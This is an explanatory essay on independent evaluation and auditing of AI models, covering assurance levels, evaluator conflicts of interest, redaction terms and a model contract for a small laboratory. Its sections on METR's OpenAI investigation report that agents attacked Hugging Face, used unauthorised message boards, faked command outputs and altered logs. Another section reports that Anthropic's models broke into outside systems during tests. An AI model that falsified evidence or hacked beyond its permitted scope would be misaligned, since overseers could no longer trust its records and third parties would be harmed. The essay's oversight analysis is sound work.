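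The reviewer doesn't have to repeat the whole evaluation. Three specialists could spend two weeks each on the threat model, a sample of transcripts and the reasoning behind the conclusions. The Institute for Progress allows $350,000 a year for a technical post. At that rate, and with 46 working weeks in a year, the six person-weeks would cost about $46,000 before overheads. If the laboratory can't find a second firm, it should describe the one it has as a contractor and not claim that anyone audited the model.

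### The proposal for frontier AI auditing

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company as well as its models. They define auditing as verifying a developer's safety and security claims, and evaluating its systems and practices against relevant standards, based on deep access to non-public information. Their audits would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the model, information security, and social harms such as addiction to AI. Auditors would choose their own measures instead of just confirming the developer's.

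The proposal defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) according to how much the auditor must take on trust. At AAL-1, the auditor spends a limited time on a particular system and relies heavily on information from the company. Brundage and colleagues consider this the best of current practice and recommend it as a starting point for frontier AI generally. At AAL-2, which they recommend as a near-term goal for the leading developers, the auditor sees more non-public information, depends less on the company's statements and assesses risks across the company. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible. At AAL-4, verification would be continuous and the auditor could rule out any significant deception by the company.

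A company of one hundred would be easier to audit as a whole than a leading developer. Fifteen interviews cover a tiny fraction of the staff at a company with thousands of employees, but at the hypothetical laboratory they could include all five safety employees, the chief executive and most of the people who prepared the training data. A small laboratory that opens its records may therefore be able to reach AAL-2, even though the proposal reserves that level for frontier companies.

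To protect independence, Brundage and colleagues would make auditors disclose their financial relationships and would require a waiting period before anyone moves between a developer and an auditor, in either direction. They also want standard terms that stop developers from shopping around for a favourable auditor. Suppose each evaluator has a 30% chance of missing a dangerous ability. A laboratory that secretly hires three and publishes only the best report has a 66% chance of getting at least one clean result, if the evaluators' mistakes are independent:

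$$1-(1-0.3)^3 \approx 0.66$$

Announcing each evaluation before it begins would remove most of this advantage, because readers would notice the missing reports.

An audit's conclusions would also lapse when their assumptions no longer held, for example after a change to the model or the software around it. Full reports would go to the company's board and executives, and in some cases to regulators, while the public might see a shorter version.

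Several of the paper's many authors work for organisations that could provide such audits, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. They know the practical obstacles better than most people but also have an interest in demand for audits. The paper accepts that auditing is no substitute for regulation and needs meaningful standards for companies to meet. An auditor who can check a small laboratory only against its own safety policy may end up certifying that it followed a very weak policy.

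### AEF-1 and the problem of payment

The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluators, publishes AEF-1, a standard that sets minimum operating conditions for independent third-party evaluations. In September 2026, the forum published an open letter with more than 100 signatories on evaluators who work inside companies. The forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) asks that AI companies not own or govern these evaluators or have other significant business with them. It also asks that evaluators keep full editorial control and accept no reward that depends on their findings.

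Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that AEF-1's rules on conflicts of interest leave large gaps. The employment check doesn't cover recent jobs, past consulting or pending job offers. An evaluator must disclose whether a competitor of the developer owns it, but the rules don't expressly bar a competitor from controlling it. Bak-Coleman also finds the rules too lenient on family ties, friendships and former employment, and objects that an evaluator's donors can hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies.

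Longer disclosure forms and waiting periods would close most of these gaps but do little about another of Bak-Coleman's objections, that evaluators who want to be invited back have a reason to be lenient. As long as access is voluntary, developers can refuse it after a harsh report without breaking any rule on payment. A laboratory can weaken that threat by giving up some of its discretion, for instance by signing a two-year contract for four rounds of testing that it may not end over an unfavourable finding.

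Evaluators that refuse payment from AI companies avoid the most obvious conflict of interest, but this limits how much evaluation they can do. METR refuses such payment and also turns down donations made by or at the direction of frontier companies' employees. In August 2026, it reported about $71 million in funding commitments over the previous six months. Few evaluators can raise that much, and Tech Policy Press warns that many are small enough to depend financially on the companies they assess.

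Paying evaluators through an intermediary would help. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a body that would accredit and fund evaluators. If it also assigned them to developers, neither side could choose the other for being easy to work with. Until such a body exists, a small laboratory will probably have to pay its evaluators directly. The simplest protection is a fixed fee that is due whatever they find and whether or not the model is released.

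### What METR answered for at OpenAI

METR's work at OpenAI in August 2026 shows how narrow an independent finding can be. METR spent six days investigating the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI provided about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' raw reasoning, and arranged conversations with staff. METR took no payment for the work, although OpenAI is one of the companies that give it free computing. The report states at the start that OpenAI redacted nothing important to the conclusions except where the text notes it.

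The agreement covered only how the agents behaved, reasoned and worked together in connection with the attack. Almost all the data came from July 7 to 13, the period OpenAI had defined as the incident. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, one of the three investigators, explains that OpenAI has said agents had used unauthorised message boards in training since May, and that the breach of its own systems continued after July 13. Both facts fell outside the investigation, as did the questions of how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the breach extended and whether the planned repairs were adequate.

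OpenAI also published its own report, which drew partly on the investigation. The investigators didn't see it beforehand and did not set out to confirm its claims. METR and Redwood Research therefore answer for their conclusions about the agents, and OpenAI answers for its statement that the problem is under control. A reader who knew only that METR had investigated could easily assume that METR had also endorsed OpenAI's statement.

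The agents had also tried to falsify some of the evidence. In more than 7% of the transcripts, agents had deliberately produced false command outputs, though the ones the investigators saw were obviously trials. The agents also altered some logs, but the investigators found no sign that they had changed the records from which OpenAI produced the transcripts. An outside evaluator who receives transcripts needs to know who, including the model, could have edited them.

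### METR inside Anthropic

On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced that a METR team had started work inside the company. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors. Outside evaluators can examine that material and publish their conclusions. Anthropic says these evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate.

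METR's team of six uses Anthropic's equipment and offices and has access similar to that of the company's own risk assessment staff. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic says it cannot veto the team's findings. Anthropic can demand redactions in categories of sensitive information agreed in advance, but it decides what belongs in those categories. The company has compared the arrangement with bank examiners who work inside the banks they oversee.

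SE Gyges had rejected that comparison a month earlier, when Anthropic first proposed the arrangement. A bank examiner works for the government and has legal powers, whereas Anthropic can send METR away whenever it likes. Gyges also points to METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre where some of those employees are based. Gyges thinks the rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify METR, and adds that free tokens are worth money and that METR received $10 million through a RAND programme whose funder gets most of its money from investors in Anthropic.

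METR's funding policy and the October terms partly address this criticism. With $71 million in commitments, METR is unlikely to need any one grant of that size to survive. Its right to publish also gives it some influence, because Anthropic would have to explain publicly why it had dismissed METR after a bad report. But neither gives METR the power to stop a release or to remain as evaluator if Anthropic wants to dismiss it. Anthropic has promised a proposal by December 15 on how governments could support such evaluators, and that support might address the lack of authority.

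METR's first large report from inside Anthropic gives some evidence of how outsourced evaluation works. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) says that the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked there from August 12 to October 29 and held about 15 interviews. That is about 28 person-weeks on the single question of how much faster Anthropic's models were improving. METR estimated that the pace was about twice the earlier rate, but would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times.

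The report corrected Anthropic on at least one point. In August, the company had said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2." *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the same document gave a central estimate just below two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the main indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Only an evaluator with access to the private figures could have made that correction.

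Readers can't check most of the reasoning, however. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it removed confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could disclose the redactions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Much of the redacted evidence was open to more than one interpretation, so another competent evaluator might have reached a different conclusion.

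On the main question, Gyges is right that METR cannot serve as a regulator. The case for the arrangement is that the public now knows more than Anthropic had chosen to say, and roughly how much information is still missing.

### The right to explain what is missing

Evaluators have not always had that right in full. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, any participating company could withdraw partway through for any reason. Companies could also redact or anonymise non-public information about themselves, and METR mentioned this only if it judged the redactions highly relevant to its conclusions. Some interesting supporting detail was left out without any note. METR sent the companies a draft a week before publication as notice, without asking for their approval.

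The terms OpenAI agreed to in November are more explicit. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project starting in early December. Transluce will not be paid, but OpenAI will cover the computing costs. OpenAI approves the staff and decides on each request for further access, and Transluce will publish its requests and OpenAI's refusals. Disputes can go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the unredacted report. Transluce will use AEF-1 to document the conditions under which it worked.

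Transluce will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it cannot publish any results about that model. This restriction is hard to defend because public evidence would then cover only released models, even though the agents that attacked Hugging Face were mostly instances of an unreleased model.

Under the terms that Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo Research also agreed not to publish what OpenAI employees told it unless OpenAI formally confirms the statement or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal. The restriction slows the work, but a formal confirmation makes OpenAI answerable for what its employees said, which a private conversation does not.

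Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain the conditions and limits of its work an essential part of the agreement. By early December, Apollo had used that right to warn that OpenAI had narrowed the four-month project, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). As a result, Apollo might be unable to determine whether OpenAI's models can act against users or whether safeguards would detect it.

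These limits matter just as much when the tester is a government. The government testers who examined GPT-5.5 could not verify its safeguards. Such testers can still report what the model can do, but only the developer can vouch for its safeguards. If the developer mentions the testers in its announcement, it should say which of its claims they did not check, because the public may otherwise assume the testers approved those claims.

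### When an outside test causes harm

An outsourced evaluation can also harm people unconnected to the model. Anthropic disclosed three break-ins by its models during hacking tests. It traced them to a misconfigured third-party environment but did not leave the remedy to the supplier. Captain Compliance's *Anthropic Resumes External AI Cybersecurity Testing After Claude Incidents* reports that the company paused outside cyber tests and resumed them by the end of August with stronger isolation, live monitoring and stricter requirements for third parties.

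Irregular and AISI also disclosed the incidents in their own tests. In an initial scan of its past evaluations, METR found no evidence that agents had hacked anyone outside. Each organisation that disclosed a problem had access to the transcripts, which a customer may not get unless the contract requires it.

If one of the affected organisations had sued, it could have blamed the firm that ran the test environment, the developer that supplied the model, or both. The firm controlled the network connection, and the developer knew best how persistent its model was. A contract between them can't settle the victim's claim, but it can make sure that somebody is watching the run and has a duty to stop it.

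### What differs for a small laboratory

A laboratory of one hundred people has less bargaining power than OpenAI. Leading evaluators may turn it away, and one that accepts may insist on its standard terms. The laboratory might have to take whatever fortnight the evaluator has free, even if its model isn't finished, or agree to a report on a subject that matters more to the evaluator than to the release decision.

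The laboratory will also find a wrong report hard to challenge. If an outside firm concludes that the model gives novices serious help with a virus, the laboratory's one biosecurity specialist has to work out whether the model is dangerous or the test was faulty. At three hours per long transcript, the specialist could read about 13 in a 40-hour week. A week's notice before publication was enough for the large companies in METR's risk report, but it may give a small laboratory time to correct a few facts and not to examine the evidence. The laboratory should ask for transcripts during testing and for the right to publish a reply.

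A small laboratory has fewer ways to put pressure on an established evaluator than a large one does. METR needs access to the strongest models for its research, which gives Anthropic and OpenAI leverage that a laboratory with a model eighteen months behind theirs doesn't have. If the laboratory provides only 2% of a commercial firm's income, the firm can afford to lose it as a customer. But the laboratory would have much more influence over a new firm with two or three clients, because its fee may pay a third of the staff. A reasonable rule would be to disclose the laboratory's share of an evaluator's income publicly once it reaches 10%.

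A laboratory that publishes its weights can also agree to redact less of an evaluation report, because results about a model anyone can download reveal much less that is commercially sensitive. It could limit redactions to hazardous biological detail, private test questions, unfixed security flaws and personal information. With most of the evidence published, outsiders could check more than they could in METR's assessment of Anthropic.

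### Contract terms that keep responsibility clear

The following terms would suit a small laboratory that pays an outside evaluator for a round of tests before a release. The time limits are suggestions.

| Subject | Term |
|---|---|
| Release | A named executive at the laboratory makes the decision and signs it. A favourable report does not count as approval. |
| Roles | The evaluator does not audit tests that it designed or ran. |
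| Scope | The report identifies the exact version of the model, the access and time available, and the questions left open. |
| Payment | The laboratory pays a fixed fee whatever the findings or release date, and provides computing separately. |
| Conflicts | Both sides disclose investments, past employment and job offers. The laboratory does not hire the evaluator's staff for a year. |
| Corrections | The laboratory has two weeks to point out factual errors and may publish a reply, but the evaluator decides on the wording. |
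| Redactions | The contract lists the permitted categories, and an outside arbiter settles disputes. The evaluator can say how redactions affected its conclusions, and the board receives the full report. |
| Publicity | Whenever the laboratory cites the evaluation, it links to the evaluator's own summary. |
| Incidents | The contract names who monitors each run, who can stop it and who warns affected outsiders within 24 hours. Both sides keep the records. |
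| Expiry | The findings lapse after six months, or sooner if the laboratory retrains the model or gives it major new tools. |
| Liability | Each side pays for its own carelessness up to a stated limit. The laboratory keeps its duties to regulators and the public. |

Large developers have been less willing to accept an arbiter than any other term. Anthropic, for example, decides for itself what falls within its redaction categories. A small laboratory has less to lose, and could name as arbiter a lawyer with the necessary security arrangements and pay a few thousand dollars for each dispute.

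When the findings expire under the contract, a laboratory that hosts its model can withdraw it, but one that has published the weights can only warn users and test again. The contract should therefore reserve the evaluator's time for a second round before the release, while the laboratory still has some influence over the schedule.

Limiting the evaluator's liability to an amount it can insure is a sensible compromise between full liability and none. An evaluator that had to pay for every harm its tests failed to predict would refuse the job or fill the report with so many reservations that nobody could use it. One that paid nothing even for gross carelessness would have less reason to check its work. The laboratory should ask to see the insurance policy before the first run and check whether it covers damage that an AI agent does to somebody else's systems.
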